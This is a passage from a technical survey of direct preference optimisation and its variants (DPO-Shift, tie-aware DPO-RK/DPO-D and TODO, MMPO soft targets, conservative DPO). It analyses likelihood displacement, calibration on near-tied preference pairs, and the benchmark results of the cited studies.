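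Most of these pairs were near ties on whether the response refused, which was what the experiment measured. Picking the winner at random between two refusals gave similar results, so the damage did not depend on the reward model finding a real difference. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs without a refusal. On a separate dataset with more varied responses and human labels, DPO raised the winners' likelihood and did not weaken refusal.

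Training on one pair can also change the likelihood of responses in other pairs. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained a model for one step on a single pair, the winner's likelihood rose, the loser's fell and an unrelated response's hardly changed, but the likelihood of a response similar in meaning to the winner also rose. A mediocre answer can therefore become more likely just because it resembles a winner. When they took one step on a whole dataset, the likelihood of many winners fell. They attribute this to the same effect, since lowering the likelihood of a loser in one pair also lowers that of similar responses in other pairs. The single-token results show that displacement doesn't require many pairs, but Razin and colleagues also prove that additional pairs can make it worse, most obviously when one prompt's winner is another prompt's loser.

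### Similar responses and equally good responses

Near-tied pairs are close in quality, while similar pairs are close in content or wording, though discussions of DPO often treat them as the same thing. Two refusals of the same request are both near-tied and similar. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" are similar in wording and probably in much of their internal representation, but only the first is right, so a similarity measure would wrongly flag them as a near tie. Two good poems on different subjects may be equally good but have little in common, so the same measure would miss them.

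The two properties often coincide because of how developers build datasets. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from UltraFeedback. In one pair, both responses are the single word "Female". In another, both responses state that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, but only the winning response calls him the protagonist. The first pair is harmless because the gradients of identical responses cancel and the implicit margin stays at zero. In the second, DPO must separate two sentences that share nearly all their content.

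DPO-Shift multiplies the loser's part of the implicit margin by a number f below 1. If a and b are the changes in the log-likelihoods of the winner and loser relative to the reference model, the quantity inside the sigmoid becomes β · (a − f · b). When both responses lose 20 log units, the ordinary margin stays at zero and the DPO loss doesn't change. With f = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the DPO-Shift quantity is −0.2, so the loss rises. With f above 1, lowering both log-likelihoods equally would reduce the loss. In the DPO-Shift experiments, a model trained with f = 1.05 soon produced unreadable text.

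DPO-Shift usually makes the winner more likely than DPO does, but it also usually leaves a smaller margin. To first order, taking one step with DPO-Shift instead of DPO changes the winner's log-likelihood in proportion to (1 − f) · u·v and the margin in proportion to (1 − f) · (u·v − |v|²). On UltraFeedback test pairs with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, u·v was positive for 71% of pairs, and u·v − |v|² was negative for 82%.

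In training runs with f between 0.5 and 0.95, smaller values raised the winners' likelihood but reduced the number of test pairs the model ranked correctly. At 0.95 the ranking accuracy was almost the same as DPO's, and the perplexity on held-out winners was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the (geometric) average probability per token, so the DPO model gave each token of a winning answer about a quarter of the probability, on average. The effect on answer quality was small and irregular. On MT-Bench the Llama model scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.44 with f = 0.95. A large recovery in the winners' likelihood did not reliably improve the answers, which is what one would expect if much of the displacement had been benign.

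DPO-Shift applies the same f to every pair, regardless of the quality gap. Shrinking the margins may reduce overconfidence, but DPO-Shift also shrinks them for clear pairs, and the experiments don't establish whether it is well calibrated.

### When the reference model favors the loser

The winner's probability can rise relative to the loser's throughout training and still end up lower. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines when this happens. Let δ be the log of the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, so δ is negative when the loser is more likely. The implicit margin is β · (δ − δ₀), where δ₀ is the value of δ in the reference model. If δ₀ is −50 and training raises δ to −10, the margin at β = 0.1 is 4. The predicted probability that the winner is preferred is then 98% and the loss is close to zero, but the model is still about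 22,000 times more likely to write the loser than the winner.

The optimal policy under reinforcement learning from human feedback also has this property. If the winner's true reward exceeds the loser's by Δ, this policy has δ = δ₀ + Δ/β, which stays negative whenever the reference model favors the loser by more than Δ/β. This is most likely for near ties, because Δ is small. At β = 0.1, a 55–45 preference is enough to reverse the reference model's ranking if that model favors the loser by up to 2 log units, compared with 29 log units for a 95–5 preference.

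Yang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 45.5% of the pairs in an UltraFeedback dataset fall on the wrong side of this line for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The values of δ₀ had a standard deviation of 46.7, while Δ/β averaged only 0.20. That average implies a typical reward difference of 0.02. As a Bradley-Terry reward, this would mean that people preferred the winner 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores were probably on a different scale. But δ₀ varies so widely that even a tenfold increase in Δ/β would barely change the 45.5% estimate. Much of that variation may reflect length, since the probability of a longer response is the product of more token probabilities. The 45.5% is therefore mostly the share of pairs in which the reference model assigned the loser a higher probability, which alone does not make it a bad model.

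The paper mainly claims that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback pursue different objectives when this condition fails. The argument relies on the infinite margin that hard labels require, but they require it for the other pairs too. If labels are sampled in proportion to people's preferences, both methods give δ = δ₀ + Δ/β, whichever response that favors.

The paper also argues that DPO stalls before reversing the reference model's preference because its gradient fades. But the weight on a pair depends only on the margin, so a low δ₀ does not reduce it at the start. A pair with δ₀ = −6.9, where the loser begins 1,000 times more likely, reaches equality at a margin of 0.69, where the weight is still a third of its maximum. At δ₀ = −46.7, equality requires a margin of 4.67, where the weight is below 1%. The fading gradient is therefore a real obstacle for pairs that the reference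 model orders very badly.

Constrained preference optimisation, a proposed remedy, subtracts an offset that depends on how likely the two responses are under the reference model. To test it, researchers deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40% of the data, then trained on the rest. A judge model compared the results with a fixed baseline on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. After correction for length, DPO won 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0% of comparisons, while the new loss won 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3%. With an ordinary reference model the gap was much smaller, with the new loss winning 26.6% and DPO 25.1%.

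For a near tie, this remedy conflicts with calibration. On a 55–45 pair whose loser the reference model favors by 46.7 log units, a calibrated model has a margin d of 0.2 and still favors the loser by 44.7 log units. To make the winner more likely, training must push σ(d) above 99%, even though people prefer the winner only 55% of the time. A developer who wants the winner to be more likely on every pair therefore cannot also expect σ(d) to match how often people prefer it.

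### What the quality gap can change

Most losses that use the quality gap depend on the model only through d, whether they alter the target, the weight or the required margin. Their gradient for a pair is therefore a multiple of u − v, the same direction as DPO's. The gap can change the size of the updates and how long they continue, but it cannot make the winner's likelihood rise on a pair where DPO would lower it.

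Separating the two responses less can still limit the fall in the winner's likelihood. In the earlier numerical example, the winner's log-likelihood fell by 0.5 for every 2 by which the log-likelihood ratio grew. If that proportion held throughout training at β = 0.1, the winner's log-likelihood would fall by 0.5 if training on a near tie stopped at a calibrated 55%, compared with 11.5 if the prediction reached 99%. In the refusal experiment, a loss that treated two refusals as equally good would have created little pressure to separate them. A benefit is therefore plausible, though Razin and colleagues did not test such a loss.

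Taking the quality gap into account does not keep the winner's likelihood from falling in pairs such as Canberra and Sydney. Their gap is large, so a soft target would allow a large margin, and an offset that grows with the gap would require one. At a target of 95%, the same proportion would lower the winner's likelihood by about 7 log units. Reweighting pairs may also change how training on one pair affects the others, with results that depend on the dataset.

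A more direct way to protect the winner is to add its own likelihood to the loss. Razin and colleagues found that such a term prevented the fall in refusal rates, although training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Afanasyev and Iov (2026) argue in *SLIME* that a relative margin does not preserve the winner's likelihood. Their loss has one term that raises the winner's likelihood, another that keeps the loser's tokens from becoming extremely unlikely, and a third that enforces fixed margins, which are the same for every pair. A term that raises the winner's likelihood does so as strongly for a marginal winner as for an excellent one, so without some weighting by quality it may reduce displacement while making mediocre answers more likely.

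## Telling the model that a pair is tied

Near-tied pairs cause trouble partly because their labels record a plain win. An obvious remedy is to allow a third label for ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) derived two losses that accept this label in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. For comparison, they also measured how ordinary DPO treats pairs of equal quality, and these measurements are the most direct evidence of overconfidence on near ties.

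Their main experiment was on Chinese-to-English translation. They sampled 32 translations of each source sentence from a 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model and scored them with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human reference. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two non-identical translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one counted as the winner. The researchers trained one DPO model on clear pairs only and another on equal numbers of clear and tied pairs. The test set had 3,980 pairs of each kind, built from sentences outside the training data.

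At β = 0.1, the model trained on clear pairs gave the held-out tied pairs an average implicit margin of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. The average is close to zero, as it should be, but the spread is very large, since a margin of 13.2 corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.9998%. Chen and colleagues describe the predictions as overwhelmingly near 0 or near 1. Their classification results, explained below, imply that the predictions were a little less extreme, with 46% of the tied pairs between 20% and 80% and the rest outside that range.

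This model had also learned to write long, repetitive translations, three times the length of the references, which BLEURT overrates. But the overconfidence doesn't depend on that. At β = 0.5, where the model translated normally, the standard deviation on tied pairs was still 9.4, and only 31% of predictions fell between 20% and 80%. At β = 1, only 23% of predictions fell in that range.

The pairs are tied by BLEURT score, but a bilingual reader might well prefer one translation in some of them. That could justify some confident predictions, but hardly as many as the model makes.

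### Overconfidence without ties in the training data

The extreme margins here came from a model that had never trained on a tie, whereas the usual account attributes DPO's overconfidence about near ties to training on them with hard labels. The model had learned to separate the best of 32 translations from the worst, and what it learned also produced large margins where BLEURT scores showed no difference. Suppose it had learned to strongly favor idiomatic English and strongly penalize omissions. If one translation is more idiomatic and the other more complete, the two effects may nearly cancel in BLEURT's score but leave a large difference in the model's.

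Training on ties with nearly arbitrary winners made the margins smaller, and their standard deviation on held-out tied pairs fell from 13.2 to 4.8. In a run at β = 0.7, Chen and colleagues also found that the margins of tied training pairs hardly grew, while the loss on those pairs rose.

Both observations make sense if the model finds nothing that predicts the arbitrary winners. The labels then cancel out across pairs, and any margin the model carries over from clear pairs raises the average loss. The model trained for only one pass through the data, which gave it little chance to memorise individual labels, so the experiment doesn't rule out margins that keep growing in longer training.

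Developers often leave near ties out of training data. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs with similar responses, and Qwen2, whose developers paired the most preferred response with the least preferred. On this evidence, such filtering removes the pairs that could train a model to express uncertainty.

However, adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO is a crude way to teach the model that a pair is tied, because it mostly made the model less confident about everything. The average margin on clear pairs fell from 8.2 to 2.4, a factor of 3.4, while the spread on tied pairs fell by a factor of 2.8. Dividing all the first model's margins by three after training would have had a similar effect on these averages.

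### Two models of a tie

The new losses replace the Bradley-Terry model with older extensions of it that give a tie its own probability. The statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed theirs in 1967. They reasoned that a judge cannot perceive a difference below some threshold α and calls a tie when the perceived difference is smaller. In terms of the implicit margin d, with ν = e^α,

- P(winner preferred) = σ(d − α),
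- P(loser preferred) = σ(−d − α),
- P(tie) = (ν² − 1) · σ(d − α) · σ(−d − α).

Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a different requirement, that the odds between the two responses should not change when ties become possible. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. This gives

- P(winner preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν · e^(−d/2)),
- P(tie) = 2ν · e^(−d/2) · P(winner preferred).

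The parameter ν controls how common ties are in both models, but on different scales. Ties disappear at ν = 1 in Rao and Kupper's model and at ν = 0 in Davidson's, and both then reduce to Bradley-Terry. Chen and colleagues assumed that two equally good responses tie half the time, which means ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. With ν = 1, Davidson's model is equivalent to two independent votes, each of which goes to the winner with probability σ(d/2), with a tie whenever the votes split.

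The DPO-RK and DPO-D losses are the negative log probability of the pair's label, which is −log P(winner preferred) for a clear pair and −log P(tie) for a tied pair. Both define the implicit margin as DPO does.

Under Davidson's model, σ(d) is still the probability that someone who expresses a preference chooses the winner. Rao and Kupper's model gives a different probability. At a margin of 1.8, σ(d) is 86%, but the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3 implies that 93% of people who express a preference choose the winner. Checking the calibration of a DPO-RK model therefore requires converting its margins with the Rao-Kupper formulas instead of the plain sigmoid.

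### One pair through DPO-RK

Suppose the model has reached a margin of 1.8 on a tied pair, perhaps carried over from clear pairs. With ν = 3, α is log 3, or about 1.1, and the model assigns a probability of 67% to the winner being preferred, 5% to the loser being preferred, and 28% to a tie. Because the pair is labeled a tie, the loss is −log 0.28, or about 1.28.

The derivative of the tie loss with respect to d is

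σ(α + d) − σ(α − d).

At d = 1.8 this is 0.95 − 0.33 = 0.62. It is positive, so gradient descent lowers the margin. Ordinary DPO would push the same pair the other way, with a derivative of −0.14. As the margin shrinks, so does the pull:

| Implicit margin, d | Winner preferred | Tie | Loser preferred | Derivative of the tie loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 87% | 11% | 2% | 0.85 |
| 1.8 | 67% | 28% | 5% | 0.62 |
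| 0.85 | 44% | 44% | 13% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |

When the margin falls below zero, the derivative changes sign and pushes the margin back up. Unlike the win loss, the tie loss therefore has a finite optimum even with a single hard label. DPO-D behaves the same way but pushes less strongly. Its derivative is σ(d/2) − 1/2, which is 0.21 at a margin of 1.8.

A tied pair that starts with d = 0 doesn't change the model until training on other pairs has moved its margin away from zero.

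For clear pairs, DPO-RK pushes harder than DPO. The derivative of its win loss is −σ(α − d), so the weight on a pair at the start is 0.75 instead of 0.5. When d reaches 2.2, DPO's weight has fallen to 0.1 and DPO-RK's is still 0.25. (The threshold α acts on clear pairs exactly as a fixed offset would.)

### Margins and the recognition of ties

Chen and colleagues trained models with each loss on the mixture of clear and tied pairs, and also used the two tie models as classifiers. Each classifier computes the probabilities of the three outcomes from a trained model's margin on a pair, and labels the pair as tied if a tie is the most probable. At the chosen settings, the Rao-Kupper classifier labels a pair as tied when σ(d) is between 30% and 70%, and the Davidson classifier when it is between 20% and 80%. A model's accuracy on tied pairs is therefore the share of those pairs for which σ(d)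 falls within the classifier's range.

The table shows the results at β = 0.1. Margins are averages with standard deviations, and where two accuracies appear, the first is for the Rao-Kupper rule.

| Loss and training pairs | Margin, clear pairs | Margin, tied pairs | Accuracy, clear pairs | Accuracy, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 87.1% / 84.4% | 33.1% / 46.3% |
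| DPO, clear and tied | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 72.0% / 59.1% | 62.1% / 82.8% |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 74.5% (Rao-Kupper) | 71.7% (Rao-Kupper) |
| DPO-D, clear and tied | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 79.6% (Davidson) | 67.9% (Davidson) |

The tie losses increase the margins on clear pairs relative to the spread of margins on tied pairs. In the two DPO models, the average margin on clear pairs is only about 0.5 to 0.6 times that spread, while with DPO-RK and DPO-D it is more than twice the spread. Rescaling the DPO margins after training would leave this ratio unchanged, so the tie labels taught the models something about which pairs are close.

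On tied pairs alone, the advantage is less consistent. DPO trained on arbitrary winners kept 83% of tied pairs between 20% and 80%, compared with 68% for DPO-D. DPO-D has a smaller standard deviation because it avoids the most extreme margins, even though it makes fewer moderate predictions. It was more accurate overall because it recognised many more clear pairs. DPO-RK beat DPO on both kinds of pair under its own rule. Raising β to 1 reduced overall accuracy to 58.5% for DPO-RK and 62.7% for DPO-D, where chance is 50%.

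### Task scores and distance from the reference

Chen and colleagues trained each variant at a range of β values and compared translation quality with the KL divergence from the reference model. Before preference training, the model scored 61.6 on BLEURT. The table leaves out the one run that collapsed into repetition.

| Loss and training pairs | Best BLEURT | Smallest KL at that score |
|---|---|---|
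| DPO, clear | 67.1 | 29.0 |
| DPO, clear and tied | 66.6 | 18.2 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied | 67.1 | 11.7 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied | 67.1 | 13.3 |

Including ties in ordinary DPO training reduced its gain from five and a half points to five. The tie losses recovered the half point and kept the model much closer to the reference model. Chen and colleagues explain that the model stays close because, when people are evenly split on a pair, the ideal DPO model keeps the reference model's ratio between the two likelihoods. Half the training pairs in this experiment were ties, so half the data trained the model to keep that ratio.

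The comparison may overstate the tie losses' advantage over DPO. DPO's score had not begun to fall at 1.55, the largest β in its sweep, so DPO might have matched the tie losses at a lower divergence with a larger β.

A smaller French-to-English experiment gave a less favorable result. All the losses reached about the same BLEURT score, 76.4 to 76.6, but BLEURT was also used to select the training pairs. On BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference, DPO on clear pairs scored 38.9, DPO-D 37.8 and DPO-RK 36.1. At the larger β values, DPO-RK's translations grew to as much as 1.57 times the length of the references, and those from one DPO-D run were more than four times as long as the references.

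In a third experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. This dataset has no quality scores, so they trained a DPO model on all of it and, for each prompt, marked the pair with the smallest implicit margin as tied. To test whether the preference labels on these pairs were informative, they swapped the winner and loser in each and trained DPO again. DPO's win rate against human-written summaries rose from 58.6% to 60.9%, so the original labels on these pairs gave little useful information. At the same β, DPO-RK won 68.0% and DPO-D 68.8%.

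DPO trained on clear pairs did as well as any variant when it could move far enough from the reference model. Its win rate peaked at 71.5% at a KL divergence of 57, and DPO-D reached the same win rate at 54. The tie losses did better close to the reference model, where DPO-RK had a win rate of 68.0% at a divergence of 12 and DPO had 63.7% at 10. With 256 summaries, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points.

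The conference version of the work, by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) under the same title, also reports gains over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. For the mathematics test, according to Chen's slides, the researchers started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solved 70.9% of the grade-school word problems in the GSM8K test set. They sampled eight solutions to each training problem and, where all eight were correct, chose two at random as a tied pair. Chen attributes the gain over DPO to the tie losses better preserving answers that were already correct.

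That explanation fits how the tie loss works. When DPO trains on two correct solutions, it has to make one less likely relative to the other. A tie label holds their ratio steady, although both can still become less likely.

### TODO, the same model with a smaller threshold

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) independently developed *TODO* (tie-rank oriented direct preference optimisation), a tie-aware loss for chat models. It uses Rao and Kupper's formulas, so it is the same loss as DPO-RK, with α set to 0.5 instead of 1.1.

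A pair from a widely used version of UltraFeedback illustrates the problem. The prompt asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally, and both responses describe her as a ballet dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 scored both responses 8.5, but the dataset still marks one as the winner.

For their main experiments they drew sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback in which 0, 10, 20 or 30% had identical scores, and trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B models on them for three epochs. DPO received the ties with a winner marked, and TODO received them as ties. The trained models scored as follows on MT-Bench:

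| Model and share of ties | DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 6.46 | 6.74 |
| Mistral, 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 |
| Llama 3, none | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| Llama 3, 20% | 6.73 | 6.91 |

TODO scored higher than DPO in all four rows, but its largest advantage for Mistral came from data with no ties. On that data, its loss is −log σ(d − 0.5), which is DPO with a fixed offset, so information about ties did not cause that gain. Adding ties lowered the Mistral scores under both losses.

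In a further comparison with different settings, DPO scored higher than TODO without ties (5.94 against 5.85), reversing the earlier order. With 20% ties, DPO fell to 5.55 and TODO rose to 5.96. Which loss does better on untied data therefore varies between sets of runs.

Human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, provide better evidence that ties help. When the training data included 17% ties, DPO's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell from 77.5% to 76.3%, while TODO's rose from 76.8% to 78.5%. These differences are only one or two points, and the standard error of one accuracy would be about 1.1 points on a test set of 1,500 pairs, the size used for UltraFeedback.

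None of these accuracies measures whether TODO recognises a tie. The UltraFeedback test set contains only untied pairs, and at α = 0.5 a tie is never the model's most probable outcome. Even when two responses have equal rewards, the model gives 38% to each and 24% to a tie. A tie can become the most probable outcome only if α exceeds log 2, about 0.69. Guo, Yin and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the most probable of the three outcomes is a win for the labelled winner, and at their setting this happens exactly when d is positive. Their test is therefore ordinary ranking accuracy, which doesn't measure the size of the margins.

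### What a tie label leaves out

The experiments above used at least four definitions of a tie: the closest of 32 translations, identical GPT-4 scores, the smallest implicit margin for a prompt, and two correct solutions. Under the GPT-4 rule, a pair with scores of 8.5 and 8.5 has a target margin of zero. A pair with scores of 8.5 and 8.4 counts as a clear win, so its loss keeps falling however large the margin gets, and DPO-RK pushes the margin up harder than DPO would. If the judge's scores vary by a few tenths between runs, whether such a pair is treated as a tie or a clear win depends on chance.

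Chen and colleagues also assume how often people would call equally good pairs ties. If people did so for only a fifth of such pairs, the right value for Rao and Kupper's ν would be 1.5, not 3. Chen and colleagues note that one could tune ν or estimate it from human judgements, but that annotation guidelines usually forbid ties, and that they knew of no substantial preference dataset that recorded them. With ν = 3, the predicted probability of a tie never exceeds 50%, but every pair built as a tie in their test set counts as one, so the tie probabilities for those pairs are too low even if a model sets all their margins to zero.

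Accuracy at spotting ties is weaker evidence than calibration because it depends only on which side of a cut-off a margin falls. Suppose people prefer the better translation 80% of the time in a group of clear pairs. Under the Rao-Kupper rule, a model that predicts 80% for these pairs and one that predicts 99.99% both classify every pair correctly. So does a model that assigns a high probability to the worse translation, since the task is only to tell clear pairs from tied ones.

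The test pairs are also the ones with the widest and narrowest gaps in each set of 32 translations. Pairs on which 60 or 70% of people would agree are largely missing, and a three-way label would fit them poorly because they need a target between a tie and a clear win.

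## Soft targets set from the quality gap

Kim and colleagues proposed Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO), which replaces each hard label with a probability that depends on the quality gap, so targets can fall between a tie and a clear win.

### From a score gap to a finite margin

MMPO first turns the gap g into a target probability,

p = σ(γ · g).

The constant γ converts points on the judge's scale into units of Bradley-Terry reward. At γ = 0 every pair counts as a coin toss, and as γ grows the targets approach hard labels. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the model's prediction:

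−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d).

The loss's derivative with respect to the implicit margin d is σ(d) − p, which is zero when σ(d) = p, or equivalently when d = γ · g. So if the gap g is finite, the loss is minimized at a finite margin. DPO would have the same average loss if it trained on many human labels for the pair and a share p of them favored the winner, so the judge's scores in effect replace those labels.

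Kim and colleagues illustrate the idea with targets of 0.95 for a gap of 9 and 0.7 for a gap of 3. A γ of 0.33 comes close to both:

| Quality gap | Target | Best margin | Weight at the start of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 95% | 2.97 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 51% | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

DPO starts every pair at a weight of 0.5, while MMPO starts a pair with a gap of 0.1 at about a sixtieth of that. MMPO therefore changes the speed of training as well as its end point. The pair's influence grows once training on other pairs has moved its margin. If a pair with a gap of 3 has drifted to a margin of 1.8, the MMPO derivative is 0.86 − 0.73 = 0.13, so gradient descent lowers the margin. DPO would raise it, with a derivative of −0.14.

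### Benchmark scores

Kim and colleagues tested MMPO on Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They fine-tuned each model on 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset, then trained it on preference pairs from either UltraFeedback, scored by GPT-4, or SHP, scored by Reddit votes. They sampled the 55,000 SHP pairs evenly across score differences so that small gaps would be well represented. The table shows the MT-Bench scores.

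| Model and preference data | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | not reported | 7.41 | 7.58 |

With UltraFeedback data, MMPO leads by at most 0.17 points on MT-Bench, a small difference for this benchmark. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 8B model on two sets of prompts, with three runs each. The average reward from their judge model separated the two sets, but the MT-Bench scores varied too much to be informative.

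The SHP results are stronger. DPO made the 7B model worse than it was before preference training, while MMPO improved it. Kim and colleagues suspect that noise in human preferences explains the difference. But votes are an odd measure of quality because they also depend on how many people read a thread. A lead of 40 votes may be large in a quiet forum and small in a busy one, yet MMPO assigns both the same target.

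A developer could also just discard the close pairs, so Kim and colleagues trained the 7B model with DPO on only the pairs whose gap exceeded a threshold:

| Data | Pairs kept | Share of data | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | all | 100% | 7.40 |
| UltraFeedback | gap above 0 | 94% | 6.93 |
| UltraFeedback | gap above 1 | 58% | 7.03 |
| UltraFeedback | gap above 2 | 35% | 7.07 |
| SHP | all | 100% | 6.49 |
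| SHP | gap above 1 | 83% | 6.76 |
| SHP | gap above 2 | 74% | 7.04 |
| SHP | gap above 5 | 57% | 7.08 |

On SHP, the strictest filter achieved about four fifths of MMPO's improvement over DPO. On UltraFeedback, removing the 6% of pairs with identical scores lowered performance by 0.47 points, but also removing more than half of the remaining pairs recovered a little of that loss. Ties can restrain DPO's margins, but it is hard to see why so few ties would have such a large effect. Chance variation between runs is at least as plausible an explanation, and variation of that size would far exceed MMPO's lead of 0.13.

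The table also shows that 42% of UltraFeedback pairs have a gap of 1 point or less. At γ = 0.33, none of these pairs would have a target above 58%.

RewardBench tests whether a model ranks the better of two responses higher. MMPO raised the average score from 59.4% to 62.3% for the 2B Gemma model, from 73.0% to 75.6% for the 7B model, and from 71.8% to 72.7% for Llama 3. The 7B model gained 6 points on reasoning but lost 2.6 points on safety.

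The loss has the same form for an explicit reward model, so Kim and colleagues also used MMPO to train reward models. Average RewardBench accuracy rose by 2.1 points at 2B and 1.3 points at 7B. They also had the reward models pick the best of 16, 64 or 256 sampled answers. With more answers to choose from, a flawed reward model is more likely to pick one it has wrongly scored highly. The ordinary 2B reward model did better than the MMPO one with 16 and 64 answers, but its MT-Bench score slipped from 5.19 at 64 to 5.16 at 256, while the MMPO model's rose from 5.11 to 5.28. This fits the claim that MMPO overfits less, though the differences are again small.

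### The calibration result

Kim and colleagues measured calibration on RewardBench's Prior Sets, which draw on older datasets of human preferences, including Anthropic's dialogues and OpenAI's summaries. The 7B model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.198, compared with 0.097 for the MMPO model. The test labels come from people and the training scores came from GPT-4, so MMPO's lower error is not just a result of reproducing its training targets.

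The lower ECE alone does not show that MMPO lowered the model's confidence, because MMPO also ranked more of these pairs correctly (67.7%, compared with 58.3% for DPO). A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than the ECE. If these accuracies apply to the same pool of pairs as the ECE, average confidence was at most 78% for DPO and at most 77% for MMPO. Both models may therefore have been about equally confident, with the ECE falling by 10 points because accuracy rose by 9. Kim and colleagues report that the DPO model was overconfident in some confidence bins and underconfident in others, so its average confidence was probably below 78%.

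It also covers all pairs together, and Kim and colleagues do not report it separately for near ties.

Their training curves are more direct evidence of margin size. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the average implicit margin rose gradually for both methods during the first two epochs, with DPO slightly ahead. MMPO's MT-Bench score dipped in the first epoch, which Kim and colleagues attribute to underfitting. In the third epoch, DPO's margin rose sharply and its score fell, while MMPO's margin stayed moderate and its score improved. A finite target should have this effect in long training. But the curve is an average, which can hide extreme margins on near ties, as in the translation experiment with DPO.

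### Choosing gamma

Kim and colleagues tuned γ on validation accuracy, which depends only on whether each margin is positive. A model that matched every target exactly would have the same accuracy whether γ was 0.05 or 5. In practice, accuracy varies with γ because γ changes how fast different pairs train and how much the model overfits. A value chosen this way may be good for ranking, but it was not fitted to how often people agree.

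The choice has a large effect on the targets:

| γ | Target for a gap of 1 | Target for a gap of 3 | Target for a gap of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 54% | 61% |
| 0.135 | 53% | 60% | 77% |
| 0.33 | 58% | 73% | 95% |
| 1.1 | 75% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If 60% of people prefer a response scored 10 to one scored 7, the right γ for that pair is 0.135. A γ of 0.05 sets the target too low, and 0.33 sets it 13 percentage points too high. At 1.1, MMPO trains the model to be almost certain of a preference that only 60% of people share. Kim and colleagues plot the conversion from score gap to target for γ between 0.5 and 4.4. At 4.4, a one-point gap gives a target of 99%, so MMPO differs little from DPO except on pairs with nearly identical scores.

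To choose γ for calibration, a developer could have people pick the better response in one sample of scored pairs, find the value that makes their choices most probable, and use it for the whole dataset. This is a logistic regression with one coefficient and no intercept. If people favored the higher-scored response in 600 of 1,000 choices on pairs with a gap of 3, the estimate of γ would be 0.135, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.18. Across that interval, the target for those pairs would range from 57% to 63%.

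A single γ can still be wrong for many pairs. An increase in the judge's score from 8 to 9 may mean more to people than an increase from 3 to 4. The judge may also favor long answers, which would make the gap too large whenever the winner is longer. Targets that are calibrated on average would then be overconfident for one group of pairs and underconfident for another.

Noise in the scores also moves the correct targets closer to 50%. In the earlier example, the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 1 point per response and true gaps had a standard deviation of 2. A recorded gap of 3 therefore corresponds to a true gap of 2 on average. If γ is 0.33 per point of true quality, the correct target is about 66%, not the 73% calculated from the recorded gap. Fitting γ to people's choices and the recorded gaps would mostly correct for this, provided the judge is about equally noisy on all pairs.

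When no scores exist, Kim and colleagues suggest estimating the gap from how similar the two responses are. In UltraFeedback, responses with larger score gaps tended to be less similar, though with wide variation. But some similar responses, like Canberra and Sydney, are not equally good. For these pairs, this method could set a target near 50% and train the model to be unsure which response is right.

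### One target for every pair

Conservative DPO (Mitchell, 2023) uses the same cross-entropy but no quality gap. It assumes that a fixed share ε of labels may be wrong and gives every winner a target of 1 − ε. The loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 1.4 for ε = 0.2.

Margins no longer grow without limit, but a pair that splits people 55–45 has the same target as one on which everybody agrees. With ε = 0.1 the model should predict 90% for both, so a perfect fit to the training targets would leave the near tie 35 points overconfident and the clear pair 10 points underconfident. A larger ε reduces the error on near ties and increases it on clear pairs. (IPO's uniform target has the same problem, at a margin of one half.)

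Kim and colleagues found that the 7B model scored 7.12 on MT-Bench with conservative DPO at both values of ε, compared with 7.40 with DPO and 7.53 with MMPO. They conclude that setting a target for each pair works better than smoothing all pairs equally. The order of the scores supports this, but MMPO's 0.13-point lead over DPO might be due to chance, and they did not report an ECE for conservative DPO.

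### Rewards as targets at NVIDIA

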